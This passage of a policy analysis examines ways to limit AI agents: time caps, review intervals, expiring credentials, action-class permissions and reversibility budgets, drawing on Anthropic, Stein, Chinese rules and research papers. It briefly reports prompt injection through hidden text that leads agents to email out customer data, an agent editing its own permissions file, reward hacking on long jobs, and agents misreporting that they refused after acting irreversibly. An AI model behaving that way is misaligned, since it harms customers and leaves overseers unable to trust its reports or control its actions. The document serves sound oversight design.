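The best evidence on actual running time is Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which timed each turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

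Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so the mix of work changed, and people returning from holiday may have replaced open-ended hobby projects with narrower tasks for their jobs. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads the same chart as showing a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

By these figures, a 60-minute cap would have interrupted fewer than one turn in a thousand in early 2026. The cap would therefore cause little disruption, but most agent work would finish well before reaching it. Long turns are rare but still matter, because one 45-minute turn contains as much running time as 60 median turns.

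Anthropic itself calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and a model that hands parts of a job to subagents (further agents that it starts) can do several things at once. Both shorten turns without giving people more control. Turns get longer when users attempt more ambitious work. The measurement shows only the net result of these effects, and the group of users was also changing quickly.

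The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that users' growing trust may have contributed. If so, the length of a turn depends partly on how much users trust the agent, and a company's turns could get longer without any change to its software.

The length of a turn also doesn't show whether it was supervised. The user may have watched for all 45 minutes, ready to stop the agent, or may have been away.

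### Twenty-five hours of work in one hour

Suppose a regulator sets a 60-minute cap when agents work at a certain speed. The developer then releases a version that runs 2.5 times as fast, and a company starts ten copies of it. Each copy stops on time. Together they have done

1 hour × 2.5 × 10 = 25 hours of work at the old speed.

If the company restarts the agents after every check, they do in a day what would have taken 600 hours at the old speed. The cap has not changed and nobody has broken it, but each check now covers 25 times as much work. Even if a reviewer needs only a tenth of the time the work would have taken at the old speed, each hour's output takes two and a half hours to review.

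The speed in this example is realistic. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the ordinary version. But faster output doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for tests to run or websites to load. If waiting took up half of an hour-long job, the faster version needs 42 minutes, and ten copies do in an hour what one copy at the ordinary speed would do in about 14 hours. Copies also help less when work is hard to divide, such as when an engineer's fix for one fault reveals the next.

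Running ten copies at once is also plausible. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from OpenAI. Agents' running time per researcher had grown from 4 to 45.6 hours in every 24, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days.

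A time cap can restrict a weaker model more than a stronger one, because the weaker model may be slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations on a test of computer use, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. A 60-minute cap would stop Sol partway through a typical task but give Astra time to finish.

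Counting the running time of all copies together solves part of this. Ten copies then use up a 60-minute cap in six minutes, although the rule has to define which agents count as copies. The cap still doesn't account for speed, so in those six minutes the faster copies together do work that would have taken two and a half hours at the old rate.

### Clocks that reset and agents that only watch

If any human input restarts the clock, a person can reset it unintentionally by answering the agent's question, as well as by clicking "continue" without reading. In Anthropic's data, 35% of the stops that Claude made on its own were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Suppose an agent rebuilding the shop's website asks whether the checkout button should be green or blue. When the owner types "blue", the agent gets another 60 minutes for all its work,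 including the customer database it is moving in the background. The log would correctly show human input every hour, even though the owner's answer had nothing to do with the database.

Agents that run for a long time and do very little present the opposite problem. Suppose an agent can't change anything and only checks every minute whether the shop's website is working, texting an engineer if it isn't. Under a 60-minute cap, it would need 504 check-ins in three weeks, and the employee would find nothing wrong at nearly all of them. Worse, the employee would get used to approving without looking.

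Anthropic had Claude score groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's rough judgements and measure autonomy rather than running time, but they suggest that leaving an agent alone for longer is not always more dangerous.

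### What a time limit does well

Despite these problems, a time limit has an advantage over no limit because it reduces how many mistakes accumulate before a person checks the agent's work. Suppose the shop's agent misreads the returns policy, accepts returns for 300 days instead of 30, and issues 20 wrong refunds an hour. If it runs unchecked from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., the shop finds 240 wrong refunds in the morning. If an employee reads the payment log every hour, there are about 20. The employee does not have to know in advance which mistakes to expect, whereas a list of forbidden actions helps only with mistakes that somebody foresaw.

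There is some evidence that long runs go wrong. In the test of long coding jobs that Bhati cites, no setup completed more than 30% of the jobs on a single attempt. In 13.8% of attempts, the researchers saw reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. The figures don't include short jobs for comparison, so they can't show that length caused the reward hacking. But they are a good reason to have somebody check the work before an agent builds on it for another day.

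A time limit also forces a company to assign someone to review the logs. Without a deadline, a busy team can keep putting the review off. The limit is simple enough for a small company to follow without a lawyer. It does less against harm done within seconds, since even a five-minute limit is too long to prevent it.

### Review intervals and expiring credentials

The running-time limit worth keeping is a maximum interval between substantive reviews, in which a named person must examine what the agent did and decide whether it may continue. Answering the agent's question about a button, for example, does not count as a review. Because the review happens afterward, the hours it covers remain unsupervised, but the agent cannot continue without the person's decision.

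The interval between reviews should be measured in the combined running time of all copies. If the limit is eight agent-hours, ten copies running at once need a review every 48 minutes. An OpenAI researcher whose agents run for 45.6 hours a day would have five or six reviews a day, which is demanding but possible. With a limit of one agent-hour, there would be about 45, and the researcher would probably approve most of them without checking. Where speed is the main worry, the limit can be set in tokens or tool calls instead of hours.

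The other good option is to make the agent's credentials expire. These are the passwords, keys or digital tokens that a system checks before it lets the agent in. Suppose the shop's payment system issues the agent a token that stops working after eight hours, and only an employee who has reviewed the payments can renew it. If the employee forgets, the agent loses access. An ordinary time limit, by contrast, works only if the harness stops the agent, and a company can leave that feature switched off. The payment system also keeps its own record of who renewed the token and when, which an inspector can compare with the company's log.

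Login expiry dates are easier to vary between agents than a general time limit. The agent that watches the website could have a 90-day login that reads one status page, while the login that issues refunds lasts eight hours. Somebody still has to decide which logins are dangerous, because expiry dates don't help identify them.

There is little evidence that expiring credentials work in practice. In Anthropic's data, 12% of the stops Claude initiated were to request missing credentials, tokens or access, so a missing credential often gets a person involved. The data do not show how many of those credentials had expired, or whether users looked at Claude's work before providing new ones.

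A company can also defeat the arrangement by having a script renew every token, so the rule has to require a person to renew each one under their own name. A token that expires halfway through a job can cause damage, for example by leaving half the customer records in the old database and half in the new one. The payment system could reduce that risk by warning the agent half an hour before expiry, then letting it finish open transactions but not start new ones.

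## Limits by class of action

A limit by class of action sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may take once a person approves, and those it may not take at all. The harness applies the limit to each tool call before carrying it out. This can prevent harm that a time limit would miss, since an agent with a valid eight-hour login can still send money to the wrong person in the first minute. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which class a given tool call belongs to.

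### A scheme with five classes

The simplest useful scheme sorts tool calls by what they do. The shop might use this one:

| Class | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up an order | Agent may act alone |
| Write | Correct a customer's contact details | Agent may act alone |
| Send | Email a customer | Agent may act alone |
| Spend | Issue a refund | A clerk must approve |
| Delete | Remove an order from the records | Forbidden |

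The shop's harness can easily enforce this limit if the agent has a separate tool for each class. An inspector can check it too, since any deletion in the log is a violation. Nobody has to estimate how long the job would have taken a person. Faster models and extra copies don't weaken the ban on deletion, because it applies to every call.

But these classes only roughly reflect how much harm an action can do. An agent that reads medical records can do more damage than one that corrects a typo in an address, even though reading seems the mildest of the five classes. Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, a Chinese guide to approval points for companies, divides actions into seven classes. Under its scheme, agents may search public material and write drafts without approval, but exports of sensitive personal data need joint approval from the business, legal, compliance and security departments.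 Payments should have two approvals or a special review, and agents should never delete logs or raise their own permissions.

The guide's seventh class covers decisions that seriously affect individuals, such as ranking job applicants. The five-class scheme would miss these, because an agent that ranks applicants only writes a list.

### Permitted lists and banned lists

A limit of this kind can list either the actions the agent may take or the actions it may not. The choice matters most for unlisted actions, which the harness refuses if the list is of permitted actions and carries out if the list is of banned ones.

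Suppose the shop's payment processor adds a tool for changing the bank account that receives the shop's income. The shop's banned list covers only large refunds and deletions, because those were the dangers its manager thought of. The agent can use the new tool immediately, so someone who tricks the agent could redirect all the shop's income. With a permitted list, the agent can't use the tool until an employee adds it to the list.

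A permitted list also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought of. If the shop starts using a new courier, the agent can't look up that courier's parcels until somebody updates the list. An employee will probably notice the problem within a day because customers complain, whereas a gap in a banned list may stay hidden until it causes harm.

A compromise is to hold every unlisted action for approval. This works if such actions are rare, but a reviewer who gets 300 requests an hour will be overloaded. Refusal is therefore the better default for payments, deletions and changes to permissions.

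### China's three kinds of decision

The main public example of a scheme like this is China's *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued it on 8 May 2026 with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. Item 6 distinguishes decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make autonomously. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. Agents may not go beyond what the user has authorised. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an unofficial English translation of the document.

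These categories match the three groups in a class-of-action cap, but the Opinions don't assign any actions to them, even though item 6 calls for clear boundaries. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans. Two companies could classify payments differently and both claim to follow item 6. It is also unclear how a user who set no limits beforehand can have the final say over an email the agent has already sent.

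Item 11 adds a second classification, by the setting in which the agent works. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

Accounts differ on whether the Opinions are binding. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of reporting by the magazine Caixin, describes agents as "barred" from spreading harmful values through human-like techniques. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the Opinions "implementation guidelines". Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal article on the risks of agents, nicknames them the "new rules" but classifies them as a policy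 document.

The text supports the last two descriptions. In the Chinese preamble, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English version, the agencies say they aim to carry out the government's "AI+" plan and promote agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) likewise presents the document as a way to create a good policy environment. Item 6 contains no penalty and doesn't specify which companies must comply. The Opinions are therefore best read as directions for officials and a signal to companies about later rules. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer whose views China Policy summarises, similarly expects policy documents and later legislation to settle the common legal questions.

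Some of the confusion may come from a different document, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services*, which took effect on 15 July 2026. *China AI Policy*, zh-ai-community's index of official documents, lists the Measures separately from the Opinions and dates the Measures to 10 April. The two are easy to mix up because the Opinions also warn against agents that make children or elderly people emotionally dependent.

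A more concrete rule followed on 6 November 2026, when the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that the notice is meant to strengthen oversight while leaving room for new products. According to ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, app stores must have app developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps. An agent may not force its way into an app whose developer has not consented. The rule thus creates a list of permitted apps, and an app that nobody has considered is off limits by default. Manufacturers must also have the agents checked during the tests their devices need for a network licence, which gives them a commercial reason to comply.

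The notice also fills a gap in item 6, which considers only the user's permission. An agent that orders goods through a shopping app also affects the company that runs the app. The Guangzhou Internet Court recently issued a preliminary order to stop the distribution of chatbot software that could click and send messages in other companies' apps. Mondaq interprets the order as requiring permission from both the user and the app's operator.

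Industry promises are even less specific. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organisations published a voluntary pact on 4 November, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The pact gives users final control over "important matters". An inspector could apply this rule only with a list of those matters.

### Permission settings in coding agents

Coding agents already use lists of this kind. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes how Claude Code reads its permissions from a settings file. The file can permit or block specific narrow tools, while potentially risky general tools, such as one that fetches data from websites, require the user's review. A programmer could, for example, let the agent read a project's files without asking, block the tool that publishes the program, and review every request to fetch a web page.

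However, the user can change this file, and Claude Code also has a mode called "dangerously-skip-permissions". An inspector therefore has to compare the file with the log to see which settings applied when the agent acted.

If an agent may edit any file on a computer and its permissions are in one of those files, it can move an action from the forbidden group to the permitted one. A company can prevent this by storing the permissions file where only an administrator can change it.

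Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to assess what each call appears to do, rather than depending on a list of tools in this way. Two calls to the same tool can therefore get different decisions.

### What 177,000 tools can do

How much a cap on a class of actions restricts an agent depends on what the agent's tools can do. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers publish these tools in "MCP servers", small programs that each offer one or more of them. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help remove documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February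 2026.

The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, and about half of the tools only read data. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. General-purpose tools, mostly for controlling a browser or a whole computer, accounted for much of the increase.

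Stein's download figures show how often people installed a server, but not which of its tools an agent then used. The falling share of read-only tools therefore doesn't show that agents now spend 65% of their time changing things. The study had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A programmer who installs a browser server just to read documentation also counts as using its tools for clicking and typing. Because browser servers are popular, this could inflate the action share.

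The data also leave out companies' private tools and many remotely hosted ones, and they lean towards software developers, who try out more tools than most people. The category of action tools is broad enough to include both editing a text file and transferring cryptocurrency. Still, the number of public tools grew quickly from about 4,900 in January 2025, with developers adding an average of more than 400 a day by February 2026.

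No regulator could keep a list of banned tools up to date at that rate. A list of permitted tools works better, because a new tool stays blocked until someone reviews it. But neither list is much use if an agent may run code it has written, because a list of named tools then no longer describes what the agent can do. Stein found signs of help from AI coding agents in 62% of the servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

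### One tool that contains every class

A browser raises the same problem without any new code. With a browser, the shop's agent can read a courier's tracking page, write a product description, send a message through a web form, buy stock and delete the shop's account with a supplier. The log records all of these as clicks and typing. A rule that names tools can only allow the browser, forbid it or require approval to use it. Allowing it permits all five classes of action, and approving every click would take longer than doing the work by hand.

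Stein concludes that narrow tools are easier to govern than general-purpose ones, because a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk and a clear use, while a browser can download both necessary files and malware. The difficulty of governing general-purpose tools affects a large share of agents. By February 2026, they accounted for half of the downloads in Stein's data, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers included tools that could act.

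The best approach is to classify each call by its effect. A command that displays a file counts as reading, and a command that removes one counts as deletion, even though both use the command line. The harness can recognise simple commands from their text. Scripts are harder, because a command to run "cleanup.py" doesn't show what the script will do. The harness could first run the script on an isolated copy of the shop's files, compare the files before and after, and require a clerk's approval if any are missing. That doesn't work for emails or payments, since their effects are outside the copy.

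An AI classifier can judge tool calls that simple rules can't, but in Anthropic's experiment, the one in Claude Code missed about one in nine dangerous commands. That miss rate is too high for enforcing a ban on deleting customer records.

The most reliable place to check an effect is the system where it happens. If the shop's database rejects all deletions from the agent's login, it doesn't matter whether the agent used a named tool, a script or a browser. Stein similarly suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate for consequential actions such as large transfers and legal registrations. The shop can't change how a supplier's website works, so there it has to give the agent a narrow tool or have a person approve anything that submits a form.

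### The same call with a different target

Knowing an action's class isn't always enough to decide whether to allow it. An agent could use the same email tool to send a customer her order status and to send a stranger the shop's whole customer list. Both calls belong to the "send" class, and the five-class scheme permits them. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of the accounts also belong to the same class.

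For actions such as sending email and deleting files, the rule has to specify the target. A shop could let its agent send an order's details only to the email address on that order and require approval for any other recipient. The agent's harness can check this by comparing two addresses, without judging what the email means. For file deletions, the rule could allow the agent to delete only from the folder for temporary files.

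This requires the company to know what its targets contain. A shared folder may hold product photos in March and employees' salaries in April. The safest default is to treat an unlabelled folder as sensitive, for the same reason that actions missing from a permitted list are blocked. Someone also has to keep the labels current, which is more work than maintaining a list of five classes.

A regulator can't easily supply those labels from outside. Stein estimated the stakes of action tools from the occupations they support, using an American survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most of the tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. But an occupation is a poor guide to the stakes of a single action. In high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handled less serious tasks, such as processing medical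 images rather than authorising prescriptions. And an ordinary file editor could change a patient's dose if given access to the right file.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Rules about effects and targets can still allow harm when several permitted steps are combined. The shop's agent may correct a customer's contact details, and it may email an order's details to the address on the order. Suppose a stranger pretends to be a customer and asks the agent to change her email address, then asks for a copy of her last order. Both steps comply with the rules, but together they give him her home address.

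Attackers can also put instructions where an agent will read them. Mondaq describes a case in which hidden text in a web page, email or PDF gets a company's agent to retrieve customer data and email it outside the company. Reading a document, reading a database and sending an email may each be a normal part of the agent's work.

The best reply is to have a person approve the plan as a whole. The agent writes out its intended steps, the person accepts or rejects them, and the harness refuses any call outside the plan. With the stranger's request, the clerk would see the change of address next to the request for the order and could ask for proof of identity. With the hidden instructions, the agent would have submitted its plan before reading the document, so the plan would not include an email to an unknown address. People probably also review a plan more critically than a single command, judging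 by the rejection rates in Claude Code.

Plans work less well when the agent can't know its next step in advance. An agent looking for a fault in the shop's website has to see the result of one test before choosing the next. A plan loose enough for that work, such as "investigate and fix the problem", permits nearly anything. A plan also covers only one job. If the stranger changes the address on Monday and a different agent sends him the order on Thursday, neither plan looks suspicious.

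A company can catch some of these cases by attaching a warning to the data. When an agent changes a customer's email address, the database could mark that record for a week, and a clerk would have to approve any order details sent to the new address. Because the mark is on the record, it works even when a second agent handles the later request. According to Mondaq, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends a related technique, taint tracing, for high-risk agents. Taint tracing follows untrusted data through a system to find which decisions and tool calls the data influences.

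Such a mark works like a banned list for sequences of actions, because somebody has to foresee the dangerous combination. An approved plan works like a permitted list, with the same loss of flexibility. The shop can use plans for routine work, such as refunds. For open-ended work, it will probably have to rely on marks and accept that they miss some combinations.

A permitted action can do harm if the agent repeats it. If the shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, the agent can issue 500 refunds of $62, a total of $31,000, without breaking the rule. The rule needs to limit quantity as well as class of action, such as with a maximum number of refunds per day across all the shop's agents. Stein suggests that, on a much larger scale, agents that can make phone calls could flood emergency lines, but considers such risks mostly theoretical so far. One company's limit would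 not prevent this if agents from thousands of companies each made one call.

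## Limits by whether an action can be undone

A limit based on reversibility lets the agent act alone if somebody can undo the action, and requires a person's approval if nobody can. Unlike a ban on deletion, it distinguishes between deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of the accounts. It would let the agent do most routine work without approval and save people's attention for mistakes that last. But "undo" has at least four meanings, and an action can be reversible in one sense and permanent in another.

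### Four meanings of "undo"

When the shop's manager says that she can undo an agent's mistake, she may mean that it is:

- Restorable: the system can return to its earlier state.
- Affordable: the return costs an acceptable amount of money and work.
- Timely: the return happens before the mistake harms anyone.
- Compensable: the people affected end up no worse off, even if the earlier state is gone.

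| Mistake | Restorable | Affordable | Timely | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent to the wrong customer | No, the recipient has a copy | No price brings it back | Only if the shop stops it before delivery | Often, unless it contained something private |
| Customer file leaked online | No, the shop can't retrieve copies | No price brings it back | Only if nobody has opened it | Rarely |
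| Database deleted, with a backup | Yes, up to the last backup | Usually | If the shop can manage without it for a few hours | Usually |
| Database deleted, no backup | No | Rebuilding it may cost more than it is worth | No | Partly |
| Shares bought by mistake | The agent can sell them, but perhaps at a lower price | Depends on the price | Only if the price hasn't fallen | Yes, with money |
| Faulty code merged into the shop's website | Yes, with one command | Yes | Only if no customer has used it | Depends on what the code did |

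Money can make up for some actions that can't be undone, but not all. Suppose the agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 and the manager notices when the price is $47. Selling them loses $3,000 plus fees, and paying the owner that amount leaves them as well off as before. But if the agent discloses a customer's home address, no payment can make it secret again.

Code is easy to restore but can still do lasting damage. If an agent's change to billing code overcharges customers for three days, one command brings back the old version, but the customers have already paid too much. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a source-code repository as reversible and an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Classifying repository changes as reversible seems right for code that nobody has run yet.

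*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, the principal must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. Under the third condition, no backup can reverse a leak. *Revisable by Design* (2026) instead classes an action as irreversible if undoing it would be prohibitively expensive.

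A limit should let an agent take an action alone only if the previous state can be restored in time and at an affordable cost. Being able to compensate for the harm shouldn't be enough, because the agent could then do any damage its company can afford to pay for.

### Relative reachability

Researchers worked on a mathematical version of this limit well before today's agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase that stands in its way. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent makes states of the world harder to reach:

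penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

Here c is the current state, b is a baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s from x and 0 if it can't. A scaling factor sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward, so that the agent walks around the vase but still breaks eggs when its job is to make an omelette.

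A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. Older methods measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline. They gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that had broken one had no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

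The known difficulty is choosing the baseline b. If b is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes that other people cause. In one test environment, a hungry person is waiting for a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. If b is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may reverse its own good work. For example, it may take a vase off a belt that would have smashed it, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to match the baseline.

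Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They project both states forward to catch delayed effects. This avoided both behaviours in small grid worlds, though they don't claim a complete solution. Somebody still has to define "doing nothing", which for the shop's agent could mean ignoring a customer's message or passing it to a clerk. The penalty would depend on which definition was chosen.

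Turner and colleagues' 2019 "attainable utility" method generalised the idea by measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also cites 2021 work in which agents learned from experience how reversible an action is. These methods are hard to apply to an office agent. The formula averages over every possible state, and nobody can list the possible states of a shop's database, its inboxes and its suppliers' websites. Developers of agent software now mostly record how to undo each tool's action instead.

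### The irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. The concern is that many minor tool calls, each of them authorised, can add up to a commitment that nobody can take back. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The agent adds up the scores as it works:

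total after t calls = score of call 1 + score of call 2 + … + score of call t

When the total reaches the budget, which the commander sets, the agent must pause and get new authorisation from a person.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a budget of 1 and scores each email at 0.05. The agent pauses after the twentieth email, when the total reaches 1. If an agent starting from zero instead deletes a large part of the order database, an action scored at 0.9, the total is still below 1 and the agent carries on. It pauses after two more emails, and a clerk then has to decide whether it may keep sending emails.

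The test also comes after the action, because Sahoo sums the scores of calls that the agent has already executed. An agent that has sent 19 emails, for a total of 0.95, could therefore delete the whole database and its backups, which adds 1. It would pause only then, at 1.95, too late for anyone to refuse the deletion. The harness could easily calculate the new total before each call and hold any call that would exceed the budget.

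An earlier check would still allow the fresh agent's deletion, which is scored 0.9. The shop would also need a limit on single actions, so that any action scored above 0.3, for example, waits for approval regardless of the total.

Sahoo's wider framework reduces both problems without solving them. Agents must show the operator their planned tool calls and how much of the irreversibility budget they expect to use, so an attentive operator could step in beforehand. The remaining share of the budget also feeds into an overall score for the quality of human control, which equals the lowest of six measures. With a budget of 1, the 0.9 deletion would leave a share of 0.1, and the framework would then forbid all autonomous actions, but only after the database was deleted. The emails would stop well before the budget ran out, because nine of them would leave a share of 0.55, and below 0.6 the agent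 may take only reversible actions.

The budget does have a clear counting rule for groups of agents. In Sahoo's scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, but the group shares a limit of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group would reach its limit before every drone had used its full budget.

Kang and colleagues instead use software that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a tool call before the harness executes it. The software scores that sequence by its weakest step, where 1 means fully reversible, and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8. A rule like this would stop the 0.9 deletion, which is only 0.1 reversible, even if it were the agent's first action. But it keeps no running total, so a thousand slightly irreversible actions would all pass. A good rule would limit both the irreversibility of each action and the total across all actions.

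Kang and colleagues tested the software on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The stronger models often did worse with the software, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they mainly show how much the limit hinders the agent's work.

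Both approaches depend on scores that people assign, so neither will stop a deletion that the developer scores at 0.04. Sahoo proposes that procurement agencies verify the scores and that regulators set minimum standards for them, and acknowledges that the framework's metrics still need to be calibrated against real data.

### Making more actions reversible

A company can also change its systems so that more of its agent's actions can be undone. This is probably the most useful effect of a cap on irreversible actions, because it rewards companies for engineering that limits damage.

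One method is to stage changes. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes in a shadow copy, holds its outward-facing actions in an outbox, and checks the whole sequence before applying or releasing anything. For instance, the shop's agent could rewrite 400 product descriptions in a copy of the website, and a clerk could compare the two versions before publishing. Checking the whole sequence might also catch the stranger who changes a customer's email address and then asks for her last order, if he does both in one conversation.

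Delayed sending works like the outbox but releases messages automatically after, say, fifteen minutes. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the messages before they go out. It would also make a login code useless.

*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy, or snapshot, before any deletion, overwrite or configuration change. The system can then restore anything within its own control, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. Waghmare and Sufi sensibly add that the system must confirm the snapshot before the action goes ahead. If it can't, the action keeps its original, less reversible classification.

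Restoring a snapshot can erase changes that other people made after it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else add a paragraph, and then restored the original. This erased the new paragraph every time. A method that merged the two versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so the recovery would have passed a simple check.

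The fourth method is to pair each action with another that compensates for it, such as a booking with a cancellation. Database engineers have used this "saga" pattern since the 1980s. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies it to agents by logging every tool call and, after a failure, running the paired actions in reverse order. If the software can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is a bad default, since a tool may lack a compensating action because nobody can undo what it does. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats unrecognised calls as irreversible, which is safer.

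Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. If one agent books a delivery van and another loads three more orders onto it, cancelling the booking strands those orders. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

Undoing actions that reach outside the company would require help from outside services. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services offer an "undo" for each request and include the conditions for using it in their reply. A service might reply that the agent can cancel an order within an hour, or that it can reverse the order but not the fee. If a travel site books a flight and a hotel with different cancellation deadlines, it would pass on the earlier one. An inspector could then read the deadline in the log.

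*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that command-line deletions take effect immediately and without confirmation, while graphical programs often offer an undo button or a warning. As a simple safeguard, a company could replace the agent's delete command with one that moves files to a bin for thirty days.

### Judging whether an action is reversible

Somebody has to decide which actions are reversible, and neither people nor models do this reliably. Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, sorted 536 publicly documented tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The review wasn't independent, and the disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who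 would repair it. Still, a regulator couldn't rely on labels that change this much when reviewed.

The right label can also depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a simple text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text in an editor with formatting.

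An inspector can avoid most arguments about labels by asking the company to demonstrate that it can undo an action. She picks a change from last week's log and checks whether an employee can reverse it without losing anything that came later. An outsider can easily measure the result, and the test exposes a company that relies on an untested backup to meet the cap.

Models take reversibility into account, though not always well. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a named passenger's flight reservation. The search displayed one reservation but reported two matches for the name. In one version, the tool's description said that the action was reversible, and the agent had a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often in this version. That would have been reasonable if they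 had told the user about the second reservation, so that the user could object. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the cases where they acted.

This test used 13 older agents. In the irreversible version, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second reservation and then cancelled neither. They may also handle reversible actions better, but Zhao and colleagues did not report results for them on the reversible version.

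*AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents sometimes take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Agents' ability to recognise when not to act was also largely independent of how well they did their tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily be better at this. A cap should therefore rely on the log of tool calls and on labels set outside the model, rather than on the agent's account.

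### Why 0.8% can still be a large risk

In a February study of a sample of nearly one million tool calls on its public API, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

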